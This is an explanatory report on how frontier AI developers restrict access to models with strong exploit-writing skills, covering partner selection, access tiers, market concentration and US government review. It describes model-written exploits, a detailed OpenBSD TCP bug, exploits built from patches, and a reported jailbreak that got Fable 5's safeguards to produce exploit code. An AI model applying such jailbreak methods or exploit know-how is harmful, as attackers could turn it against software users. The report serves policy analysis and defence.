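# Who Gets Early Access to Frontier AI Models: Partner Selection, Market Concentration and Safety

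## Why some frontier models are released only to chosen partners

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to offer the model to the public. The model was unusually good at finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. In the announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic put it ahead of "all but the most skilled humans" at both. Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything as strong. Most of those it named were large American technology firms.

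Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In a restricted release, a developer makes such a model available only to chosen or vetted users, either before general release or instead of it. An access programme is the set of rules and contracts the developer uses to run the release. Anthropic has one called Project Glasswing, and OpenAI has one called Trusted Access for Cyber. Both aim for differential access, which means managing who can use an AI capability so that defenders gain more from it than attackers do.

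### Flaws, exploits and patches

Nearly all software contains mistakes, and most are harmless. A vulnerability is a mistake that an attacker could use, for example to crash a computer or take it over. An exploit is the program or crafted message that uses the vulnerability. A patch is the corrected code that the software's maintainers publish. It protects a computer only after someone installs it.

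The worst case for a defender is a zero-day, a vulnerability that attackers are already using when it becomes public. Anthropic uses the term more loosely, for any flaw that the software's developers did not know about. It claims to have found thousands of zero-days in this looser sense, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It did not say that attackers were using them.

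Publishing a vulnerability warns users but also alerts attackers, so the usual practice is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maintainers privately, gives them time to write a patch, and then publishes the details. The customary period is 90 days, according to Tech Brew. On the day of the announcement, Anthropic's researchers set a limit of 90 plus 45 days for the flaws they had found (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*). OpenAI sets no fixed deadline by default.

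Defenders and attackers do the same work to find a software flaw. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a program, its source code and an isolated computer to run it on, with a one-paragraph prompt essentially asking it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, identified possible mistakes and ran the program to test them, until it either found nothing or produced a bug report with a demonstration attack. The demonstration shows a maintainer that the bug is real and what the patch has to stop, but an attacker can use it to exploit the bug.

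Anthropic could not easily have separated the model's skill at patching software vulnerabilities from its skill at exploiting them. Its researchers say they never trained the model specifically for security work. Both skills came from general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

Most of the improvement, though, was in exploiting vulnerabilities. Claude Opus 4.6, which was already publicly available, was good at finding them but poor at exploiting them. It produced working exploits for a set of Firefox flaws only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits and achieved partial control in 29 more cases. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning. The case for withholding Mythos Preview would have been much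 weaker if it had only been better at finding vulnerabilities.

AI agents had also been misused before. In 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group used them against roughly 30 targets, with the AI handling most of the operation (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access to its*).

Carlini and colleagues still expect defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run. They compare the new models to fuzzers, tools that feed a program large amounts of random input to detect crashes. People worried that fuzzers would help attackers, and they did, but fuzzing is now a routine part of defence. The analogy is probably weaker than they would like, since a fuzzer finds crashes but doesn't write exploits. The researchers worry about the transition period, when attackers could get more out of the new models than defenders do.

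### One flaw, from discovery to installed patch

OpenBSD is an operating system known for its security, and people use it to run firewalls, among other things. In 1998 its developers added a feature to its code for TCP, a basic protocol for sending data over the internet. TCP numbers the bytes it carries. With the new feature, a receiving computer could report which ranges of bytes had arrived, so the sender had to resend only the missing ones. OpenBSD kept a list of the gaps. After each report, it shortened or deleted the gaps that had been filled and, where necessary, added a new one at the end.

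The code had two bugs. First, it checked that the end of a reported range was plausible, but not the start. Second, if a single report deleted the only gap on the list and also required a new one, the program tried to attach the new gap to an entry that no longer existed, which crashed the machine.

To trigger the crash, an attacker had to report a range that started both before the gap and after the last byte acknowledged. Both conditions could hold, though they look contradictory, because the byte numbers are 32 bits long and wrap round to zero when they run out. OpenBSD decided whether number *a* came before number *b* by checking the sign of *a* − *b*, which works only when the two are within 2³¹ (about 2.1 billion) of each other. OpenBSD didn't check the start of the range, so an attacker could place it roughly 2³¹ away from the real data. Both comparisons then came out true, and the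 attacker could crash any OpenBSD machine that answered over TCP.

Anthropic's researchers used a model to find a flaw that had been in OpenBSD for 27 years. They found it in a batch of a thousand runs that cost under $20,000. The successful run cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which one it would be. The researchers normally have a second copy of the model check each report, then pass the most serious ones to human experts before telling the maintainers. OpenBSD's maintainers had released a patch by 7 April.

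Releasing a patch can help attackers, because anyone can compare the old code with the new and work out what was wrong. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a flaw's public reference number and the identifier of the code change that fixed it, and the model used them to write exploits for Linux. One exploit took less than a day and cost under $2,000, while the same job used to take a skilled researcher days to weeks. Attackers can therefore exploit a flaw sooner after its patch appears, which puts people who install updates late at greater risk.

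A partner's head start is the time between its first access and when outsiders can use an equally capable model. Before a patch exists, the head start makes it less likely that an attacker will find the same flaw, though someone may already know of it. Someone could have known of the OpenBSD bug, for example, during the 27 years it went unreported. Once the patch is out, the head start gives users time to install it before attackers have a model that can turn patches into exploits.

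A head start can't make people check and repair flaws faster. Anthropic publishes a count of the possible flaws it has found in open-source software. On 2 November 2026 the count stood at 37,966. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed about 94% as real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, many of them without that outside review, and knew of patches for 629, or about one in eight. Patches always lag behind reports, and the count leaves out whatever partners fixed in their own products. Even so, at that pace, a head start of some months is enough to fix only a small share of the flaws, and Anthropic adds that a released patch may not be widely installed.

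### What Project Glasswing offered at launch

Anthropic named eleven launch partners when it announced the programme. Nine are technology companies: Apple, the cloud operators Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the chip and network-equipment makers NVIDIA, Broadcom and Cisco, and the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. The other two are a bank, JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them in the announcement.

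Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits to cover substantial use of the model during the preview. After that, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also donated $2.5 million through the Linux Foundation to two open-source security efforts, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. The credits presumably cost Anthropic less than their face value, since they are a discount on its own product. The donations were cash for the volunteers and small teams who would have to deal with the bug reports.

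In return, the partners were to use the model only for defence. Anthropic expected this defensive work to include searching the partners' own code, probing finished programs without seeing the source code, and running penetration tests, which are simulated attacks on a system. The partners would share lessons with one another "to the extent they're able", and Anthropic would report publicly within 90 days.

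Anthropic justified its choice of partners on the grounds that their systems make up a very large part of what attackers can target, and that a fix from Apple or Microsoft protects every customer who installs it. That argument is reasonable, but these firms also had commercial stakes in the model. Participants could use it through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so these three members of the programme were also sales channels for the model. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and Nolan reports that their shares were among several that fell by between 5% and 11% in March, when news of the model leaked and investors questioned whether customers would still need such products. Anthropic itself suggested that an independent body might be better suited to host the work in the medium term.

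### The other ways to release a model

Developers usually make a model generally available, so that anyone who accepts the terms can use it on the developer's servers. Defenders then get no head start on attackers, and the developer has to rely on safeguards that detect and block dangerous requests. These safeguards are imprecise in security work, because a defender and a criminal can send identical requests. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the safeguards on its generally available models block most cyber work, including legitimate work.

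A developer can go further and publish a model's trained parameters, making it an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. A hospital's two-person security team can then use it without asking permission, and outside researchers can study its internals. But the developer can never recall the copies or see what people do with them, and users can remove the safeguards.

A developer can also release nothing. It can still do some good with the model, as Anthropic's own staff did by finding the OpenBSD flaw. But it can't do much about closed commercial software, because normally only the owner can read the code. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers such software only where the company is authorised to examine it. Withholding a model also doesn't stop rivals from building their own. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026),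 Anthropic expected many other developers to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. If that is roughly right, releasing nothing would have used up the warning time and left most defenders no better prepared.

Restricted release avoids some of these problems but creates others. A private company decides which defenders get access, and the rest keep working with weaker tools. Outsiders also have to trust claims they cannot yet check. In April more than 99% of the flaws Anthropic had found were still unpatched, so it could not responsibly describe them. Instead, it published cryptographic fingerprints of some findings, which will let people confirm later that it had them at the time. flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* questioned whether the restricted model had been used to find one celebrated flaw. The official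 notice, dated twelve days before the launch, credited only "Claude", which could have meant the publicly available Opus 4.6. The researcher who found the flaw has since confirmed that he used Mythos Preview.

Developers had held models back before. In February 2019, OpenAI published only a small version of its text-generating model GPT-2 because it feared that people would use the full version for spam and fake news. It released larger versions in stages and the complete model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

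### The arrangement in December 2026

At the start of June, Anthropic still said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards good enough to release a Mythos-class model to the public. Later that month, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as the same underlying model with the safeguards lifted in some areas.

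The current pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes a single model under two names. Fable is open to all paying users, but when its safeguards flag a request about cybersecurity or biology, a less capable model usually answers instead. Mythos costs the same, $8 and $40 per million tokens, but organisations have to apply for it and show that they do cybersecurity or biomedical research. Individual security researchers can also apply, for the lowest of three tiers, through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which took in the Glasswing members in October.

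Mythos and Fable are nearly identical outside the subjects covered by the safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 75.3% for Mythos and 74.6% for Fable on a test of scientific research tasks, and attributes the gap to the safeguards. Outsiders, who could not use the model at all in April, can now use it with restrictions in two fields.

That makes the head start harder to date, and rivals are also narrowing it. Anthropic reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scored 61% on one cybersecurity test, about the same as the previous Mythos (61.7%) and well below Mythos 5.2 (76.3%). The comparison is rough because each company's score comes from a different set of tasks.

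Anthropic most recently widened access on 30 November, when it opened Mythos 5.2 to verified security teams in the US public sector through GovCloud, Amazon's cloud for American government work. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) describes GovCloud as the first region where approved customers can use Mythos on work subject to US arms-export rules. Access is much broader than in April, but users still need Anthropic's approval to use the model's full security skills, and the US government takes part in the review for the highest tier.

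Selective release raises three questions. Who benefits from early access, and does the benefit last once outsiders catch up? Who else could developers give access to without also giving it to attackers? If a few companies supply the chips, cloud services and models, and also get the first chance to fix their own software, is everyone else safer, or more exposed when one of those companies fails?

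## How developers decide who gets access

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic gave early access to organisations whose software a great many people depend on, while OpenAI let defenders of any size apply and checked who they were. Their rules have since grown more alike, mostly because Anthropic has added its own application process.

### Matching the model to the defender

Researchers set out a general method for this choice in 2025, before either programme existed. The developer first scores the model's security skills. One suitable scale comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, and runs from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-funded state's hackers). A model that scores 2 on one kind of task and 5 on another counts as a 5. Safeguards can lower the effective score, and tools that customers build around the model can raise it, so the score is partly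 a forecast.

The developer then sets a goal, the more specific the better. A goal like "fewer flaws in open-source software" leaves almost everybody eligible. If the goal is to catch flaws while programmers are still writing the code, the natural recipients are those programmers and the companies that make their tools.

Next the developer rates each candidate on criticality and maturity. Criticality is how much depends on the organisation, judged by its market share, the number of people it serves and the essential services that rely on it. Maturity is how well the organisation protects itself and whether it has the staff to use an AI tool. No organisation should get advanced capabilities without meeting a minimum standard, which includes decent security, some oversight of how employees use AI, and no history of malicious behaviour.

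Two groups come first. "Keystone defenders", such as Apple or Microsoft, are critical and mature. "Low-maturity critical actors", such as many energy and water companies, are critical but need help with their security and adopting the tools. "Force multipliers", such as independent security researchers, come next. Few people depend on them directly, but they can find flaws in everyone else's software.

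The model's score and the candidates' ratings point the developer towards one of three approaches:

- **Promote Access** suits weaker models. The developer opens the model to everyone and may pay or otherwise encourage defenders to use it.
- **Manage Access** suits models in the middle. The developer checks identities and sorts users into tiers, with fewer restrictions for those it trusts more.
- **Deny by Default** is for models that could give a small criminal group the abilities of a state. Only a few defenders get in, under close monitoring.

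Each approach has drawbacks. A developer that promotes access can no longer see what people do with the model. Tiered access takes a lot of administration and can widen the gap between rich and poor defenders. Denying access widens that gap further and leaves most defenders unprepared if an attacker steals the model or builds an equally capable one.

### Glasswing and the 100 million people

In April, Anthropic was close to Deny by Default, having admitted only about fifty organisations. The 2025 method included profiles of six examples of keystone defenders in the private sector: Apple, Microsoft, Linux, Amazon Web Services, CrowdStrike and Cisco. All six were among Glasswing's launch partners, with Linux represented by the Linux Foundation.

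Anthropic explained its choice of partners in general terms but published no scoring rule. Open-source maintainers could apply through its existing Claude for Open Source programme. Other organisations had to make their own case, and Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that they spent two months lobbying for access. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) points out that every launch partner is headquartered in the United States. IBM, which announced on 19 May that it had joined, is also headquartered there.

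Anthropic stated its criterion most clearly on 2 June, when it extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. The new group included organisations in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, which had little representation in the first group. Anthropic said a successful attack on the code of any of the new organisations could be catastrophic. It estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people for most of them.

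That figure describes most of the organisations Anthropic had already chosen, and Anthropic did not present it as a cut-off. It also did not explain how it counted, which matters because a supplier's total can include the people its customers serve. A water company that serves five million people can expose five million, while a little-known firm that sells control software to fifty such companies can expose 250 million. Counting this way favours suppliers over the utilities and hospitals that buy from them, and many of the June additions were vendors, meaning companies or non-profits whose code other organisations rely on.

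Anthropic declined to name the newcomers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so outsiders cannot check the estimate. The Financial Times did identify NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, as two of them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

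Each new member also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model. This requirement is sound, since anyone who breaks into a partner's account gets the model too. But it makes it harder to reach neglected sectors, which was an aim of the June expansion. A water utility with poor security, for example, is a critical organisation that needs help but is among the most likely to fail the check.

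### Ownership and nationality

Some firms are ineligible for access regardless of how many people use their products. Anthropic does not offer its services in China or Russia, and its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to companies controlled by owners from such regions, wherever the companies operate. Control includes any direct or indirect stake above 50%, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company is ineligible.

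Anthropic gave two main reasons. Chinese law can compel a company to hand over data or cooperate with intelligence services. Such companies could also improve their own models through distillation, which means training them on Claude's answers.

The ownership rule came seven months before Glasswing and applies to every Claude model, so Anthropic did not write it with the programme in mind, but it still limited who could be a partner. Mosk lists Huawei, Lenovo, Yandex and Kaspersky among the firms that could not get Mythos Preview at any point. Lenovo sells computers worldwide, and that reach alone would have made it a plausible candidate.

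### From a partner list to an application form

Anthropic could not keep choosing partners by hand for long. In the June announcement, it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools.

Anthropic first widened access without letting the new users prompt the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced in August that business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their own code through a product called Claude Security, and that security companies would build the model into their products. Customers get a list of flaws and suggested patches but cannot ask for an exploit. Anthropic argues that most of the danger comes from users who can steer the model directly.

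Direct access came in October through the Cyber Verification Program. Until then, the programme had only relaxed the safeguards on Anthropic's weaker Opus and Sonnet models. It now includes Mythos and has three tiers, which Anthropic describes as follows.

| Tier | Main uses | Who may apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
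| Red Team Access | Authorised attack simulations, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Attack simulations on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Organisations applying for Defense Access supply their legal name, address and business registration number. Individuals show a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. Applicants describe their security work, and organisations confirm that they use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. From 15 December, the second proof must be one that a fake website cannot capture.

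Red Team Access, named after the "red teams" that organisations pay to attack their own systems, takes more paperwork. Applicants must attest to precautions including background checks and company-controlled devices. An in-house team must also prove that its employer runs a serious security programme, for example with a recognised security certificate or a bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws) that has run for at least a year. The team also needs evidence of its own skill, such as professional certificates or published research.

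No tier permits extortion, election interference, mass destruction of data or attacks that cause physical damage. Access normally covers only the user's own systems. A security firm that wants to use Mythos for its clients needs separate approval, and its clients may not prompt the model or see its raw output.

Anthropic keeps considerable discretion over eligibility. The October version of the rules lists grounds on which it may find an organisation ineligible, including the legal environment where the organisation operates and the risk that someone could compel it to share access. Anthropic is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. The ownership rule reflects much the same concerns, but staff now weigh them case by case. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

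The choices made in April still affect who gets the highest tier, Specialized Access. Glasswing members move into it without new approval for the current models. A newcomer has to show that it is allowed to test critical systems and that the Red Team tier is too limited for its work, then go through the joint review with the US government. Anthropic says that running critical infrastructure is not enough to qualify. Two equally important companies can therefore face quite different requirements if one of them joined Glasswing early.

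Anthropic has moved from Deny by Default to Manage Access by adding tiers, identity checks and a form that anyone can fill in. Only Specialized Access still resembles the original programme.

### OpenAI's identity checks

OpenAI started with Manage Access. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February, two months before Glasswing. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that OpenAI wanted to know who was sending a request because a defender and an attacker can send the same one.

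A week after Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI said it would expand its trusted access programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It promised to decide who gets access using "clear, objective criteria" and as much automation as possible. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) does not mention Anthropic, but seems to be responding to it when it says OpenAI does not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

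Individuals apply to OpenAI's cyber defense program on a web page, and companies apply through an OpenAI representative, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. For individuals, the check consists of a photo of a government ID, which a company called Persona processes (Willison, 2026). Anthropic also uses Persona, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*.

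A passport check confirms who a user is but reveals little about what they will do. It mainly deters people who do not want OpenAI to know their names, and would do less to stop a state's hackers, who can presumably get real documents. So OpenAI also monitors use and still blocks requests it considers malicious, such as stealing passwords. Since 1 June it has required individuals who use its most permissive models to turn on stronger login protection, because a criminal could bypass the check by stealing a verified account.

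OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates what users get at each access level with the example of a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. When a user asks for a working exploit, ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses or offers something safer, such as a scanner that detects vulnerable versions. With trusted access, the same model writes the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on. If the user then wants to run the exploit against a live website, the model will only help with defence. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive version, builds the attack and tests it on a local copy.

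OpenAI expected GPT-5.5-Cyber to refuse fewer requests than GPT-5.5, but not to be much more capable. Its tiers therefore mostly limit what users are allowed to do with the model, whereas Glasswing limited who could use the model at all. That difference was large in April but shrank once Anthropic released Fable to the public.

OpenAI's top tiers are also more selective than its principles suggest. It gave the April model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, first to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers, and GPT-5.5-Cyber to defenders of critical infrastructure. People can get the first level of access by proving their identity, but beyond that OpenAI too considers how important their work is.

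By the summer OpenAI had made Trusted Access part of a larger programme called Daybreak, which also includes the code-scanning tool Codex Security and a scheme for security companies that want to build OpenAI's models into their products. These companies can register an interest, but OpenAI warns that this guarantees neither a place nor access to a model. In August OpenAI split access into two tiers, Blue and Red. Morris explains in *Daybreak Blue and Red Give Defenders New Access to Frontier AI* that Blue gives approved defenders GPT-5.6 Sol with adjusted safeguards, while Red adds specialised models for riskier research. SiliconANGLE reports that even Red customers cannot use the new GPT-5.6-Cyber to look for weak points in live systems.

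### Records and prices

Both companies want to see what users do, which caused problems for customers with zero-data-retention contracts, under which the developer stores neither their prompts nor the model's answers. Without these records, nobody can later check what a suspicious user did. OpenAI warned in April that it might limit these customers' use of its permissive models, especially when they used the models through another company's platform.

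Anthropic was stricter at first. Under its early application form, *Cyber Use Case*, customers with zero-retention arrangements were ineligible. By July, Anthropic let those using its API set up a separate workspace with storage switched on. Mythos now comes with 30 days' storage by default, though eligible customers who already had a zero-retention arrangement can keep it. Anthropic is also preparing a system that would run automated checks on records held in the customer's own infrastructure.

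Price is a smaller obstacle than it used to be, because Anthropic has cut its charge per token by 68% since the preview. If the OpenBSD search described earlier cost $20,000 at preview prices, the same number of tokens would cost about $6,400 today, which Microsoft could easily afford but is still a lot for a volunteer.

Credits fill some of the gap. By far the largest sum, Anthropic's $100 million, went to participants in Glasswing, the programme that was hardest to join. OpenAI's $10 million was for teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) lists four specialist security firms, Socket, Semgrep, Calif and Trail of Bits, as the first recipients. In August Anthropic added a $35 million fund of credits for organisations that help secure open-source projects.

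### Four applicants

Imagine four defenders who try both companies, first in April 2026 and again in December.

The first is a large American **cloud provider**. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were in Glasswing from the first day. A competitor that was not included could apply to the Cyber Verification Program today and would probably get Defense Access within days. It would also have little trouble documenting a red team. Only Specialized Access would be in doubt. OpenAI would very likely accept the company too, since it named Oracle and the network company Cloudflare among its first participants. Anthropic would immediately reject the same provider if a Chinese parent owned 60% of it.

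The second is a **hospital software vendor** with 150 employees, whose system holds the records of 20 million patients. It was an unlikely choice for Glasswing in April. By June its sector was on the list, but it reached only a fifth as many people as Anthropic said most partners did, so it would have needed another reason to be included. In December it can get Defense Access to check its own product if it is a registered business with reasonable login security. If it has no red team and pays an outside firm to test its systems, that firm has to apply for Red Team Access itself. The vendor could have asked OpenAI for trusted access in April, and its reach would hardly have mattered for the basic tier.

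The third is a hypothetical **open-source project**, maintained by two volunteers, whose code for unpacking compressed files runs on a billion devices. That is a wider reach than most of Glasswing's members have. But in April the volunteers would have had to apply through Claude for Open Source or hope that a partner examined their code. They may well have no business registration number, so today each would apply to Anthropic separately, as an individual with a passport and a paid plan. Neither could get Red Team Access. At OpenAI, both could have verified their identities in April. According to jakubfras in *Part 1 OpenAI Daybreak Explained*, nobody has to join an enterprise programme just to scan code they own. OpenAI also gives credits and access to Codex Security to maintainers of critical projects, but it chooses which maintainers receive them.

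The fourth is a **freelance researcher** who earns a living from bug bounties. Mosk found that outside researchers got no access to Mythos Preview and had to work with public models. Anthropic now admits them to Defense Access, where they may confirm that a flaw is real but may not develop exploits in general. The two activities are hard to separate because researchers usually confirm a flaw by exploiting it.

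A freelancer who trades as a company can still apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access as a testing firm. The firm can support its application with one recent public credit for finding a flaw, provided the credit is in the firm's own name. It must also meet the security requirements, and Anthropic does not promise to approve every applicant with the right documents. OpenAI is more open to freelancers. Its rule on login protection covers individuals who use its most permissive models, so a freelancer can be a candidate for them.

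The cloud provider gets access everywhere, and the date makes little difference, but it matters a great deal for the other three. In April, OpenAI's basic tier was open to all of them, while at Anthropic they needed an exception or someone else's help.

### Why reach favours large firms

Anthropic can end up giving access to big companies even if nobody there prefers them. Suppose one company has 500 million users, a hundred others have five million each, and no two of the hundred share users. Fixing the one company's software protects as many people as fixing the software of all hundred. But working with the hundred means vetting a hundred applicants instead of one, and each extra partner brings more accounts that an attacker could steal. A developer with a small staff and a few months' lead will pick the single company, which is a sensible choice given the information it has.

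Measuring each organisation's reach separately can also leave out an entire sector. None of the hundred smaller companies comes close to the threshold of 100 million people, although together they have 500 million users. If they all sell to hospitals, every hospital could be at risk without any of these companies meeting the threshold.

The 2025 method also counts market share directly, listing an organisation's share of revenue and its use by other businesses among the signs of criticality. The maturity test favours large firms too, since those with the most customers tend to have the security staff, certificates and controlled devices. Small open-source projects are the main example of wide reach without a large market share, and the maturity test hurts them most. The two volunteers easily pass the criticality test but have almost no evidence of maturity.

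Choosing partners by reach also ignores how well an organisation could manage without help. Apple has a large security team and would have found some of its flaws anyway, while the hospital vendor might have found hardly any. The 2025 researchers recognised this problem and gave weaker critical organisations the same top priority as keystone defenders. They expected market pressure to push keystone defenders into adopting AI for security, though perhaps too slowly to stay ahead of attackers. Glasswing's launch list included the keystone defenders but very few of the weaker organisations.

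Identity checks avoid most of this at the bottom tier, where a freelancer and a bank provide much the same kind of evidence. At higher tiers, the same well-known companies reappear. Of the 17 organisations that OpenAI named as early participants in April, eight were large financial firms and five were already Glasswing launch partners: Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. The list probably overstates large firms' share of the programme, since companies like to advertise well-known customers and OpenAI was admitting individuals at the same time. Still, those five gained both early access to restricted models through Glasswing and a place in OpenAI's trusted programme within ten days.

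## How the US government came to share the choice of partners

In April 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI chose their partners themselves. By the end of June the Trump administration was approving who could use Anthropic's strongest model, and OpenAI had limited its newest model to a short list at the administration's request. An executive order had set up a voluntary process for reviewing models, and the Commerce Department had separately used export-control law, which is compulsory.

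The White House had also intervened informally that spring, when it opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos Preview to about 70 more organisations. It cited national security and doubts that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both them and the government.

### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

President Trump signed the order on 2 June. Much of it concerns defending government computers, with clauses on a Treasury-led clearinghouse for software flaws and on help for rural hospitals, community banks and utilities. Section 3 covers frontier models. The full text is in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.

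The process starts with classified tests of AI models' hacking ability. The order gave several agencies 60 days to develop these tests and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects secret government systems, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. Developers learn the results only "as appropriate". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that officials could widen or narrow their review under such a threshold without telling the public.

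A developer can ask whether a model it is still building counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The order counts the 30 days back from the partners' access, although press reports often describe them as 30 days before public release. The order does not limit how long partners can then have the model before everyone else.

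The developer also works with the government to select those partners. The order's stated aims are to promote "secure innovation" and to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The second aim points to power companies and hospitals, but the first could justify choosing almost any technology firm. The law firm A&O Shearman notes that the order contains no criteria for choosing partners. The order also has no procedure for resolving disagreements between the developer and the government.

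Finally, a clause rules out reading section 3 as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. The clause does not limit officials' powers under other laws, so it protects developers less than it might appear to. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export law to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic.

The leaked draft that circulated in May would have given the government 90 days with each model before its public release, according to ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public*. Some in the industry had wanted 14 days. Trump was due to sign the draft on 21 May but backed out hours beforehand, according to the lobbying firm BGR, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. A 90-day review could have used up a quarter to a half of the 6 to 12 months' lead that Anthropic expected to have, before any private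 defender got the model. A 30-day review uses up a third as much.

Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought the two versions were otherwise practically the same. He said industry still had reason to fear that a voluntary system would become mandatory.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. On 12 June the Commerce Department directed it to stop all foreign nationals from using them, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees there. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone.

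The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner and an important backer of Anthropic. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Their prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people. It later tested other models on the same material and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker ones, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the one exploit. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research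 and also found no risk beyond those other public models already posed.

Stamos organised an open letter asking the administration to reverse the decision, and nearly 150 security leaders signed it, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). He feared that American companies would conclude they could not offer models for defensive research. The public evidence mostly supports the critics on the jailbreak. The government may have had other information, but its letter to Anthropic gave no details of the concern.

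The legal basis was also new. Export controls normally cover goods, software and technical information that leave the country or reach a foreigner inside it. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (Mayer Brown, 2026) explains that Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Commerce also treated remote use as an export, although it had said in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014 that letting customers use software over the internet without receiving the code was not an export.

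The Commerce Department relied partly on a rule about foreign military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking skills gave the department some factual grounds for concern, but knows of no precedent for extending the rule to every foreigner. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its authority.

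### The approved return

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed access to Mythos 5 again for "certain trusted partners". Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that an annex to his letter named more than 100 American institutions, including companies and government agencies. Foreign employees of these institutions and of Anthropic could also use the model. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had been using Mythos models through Glasswing earlier in June.

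Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, stayed offline for several more days. That makes sense if the government trusted a list of known users more than it trusted safeguards. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses harmless programming requests more often. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after the directive.

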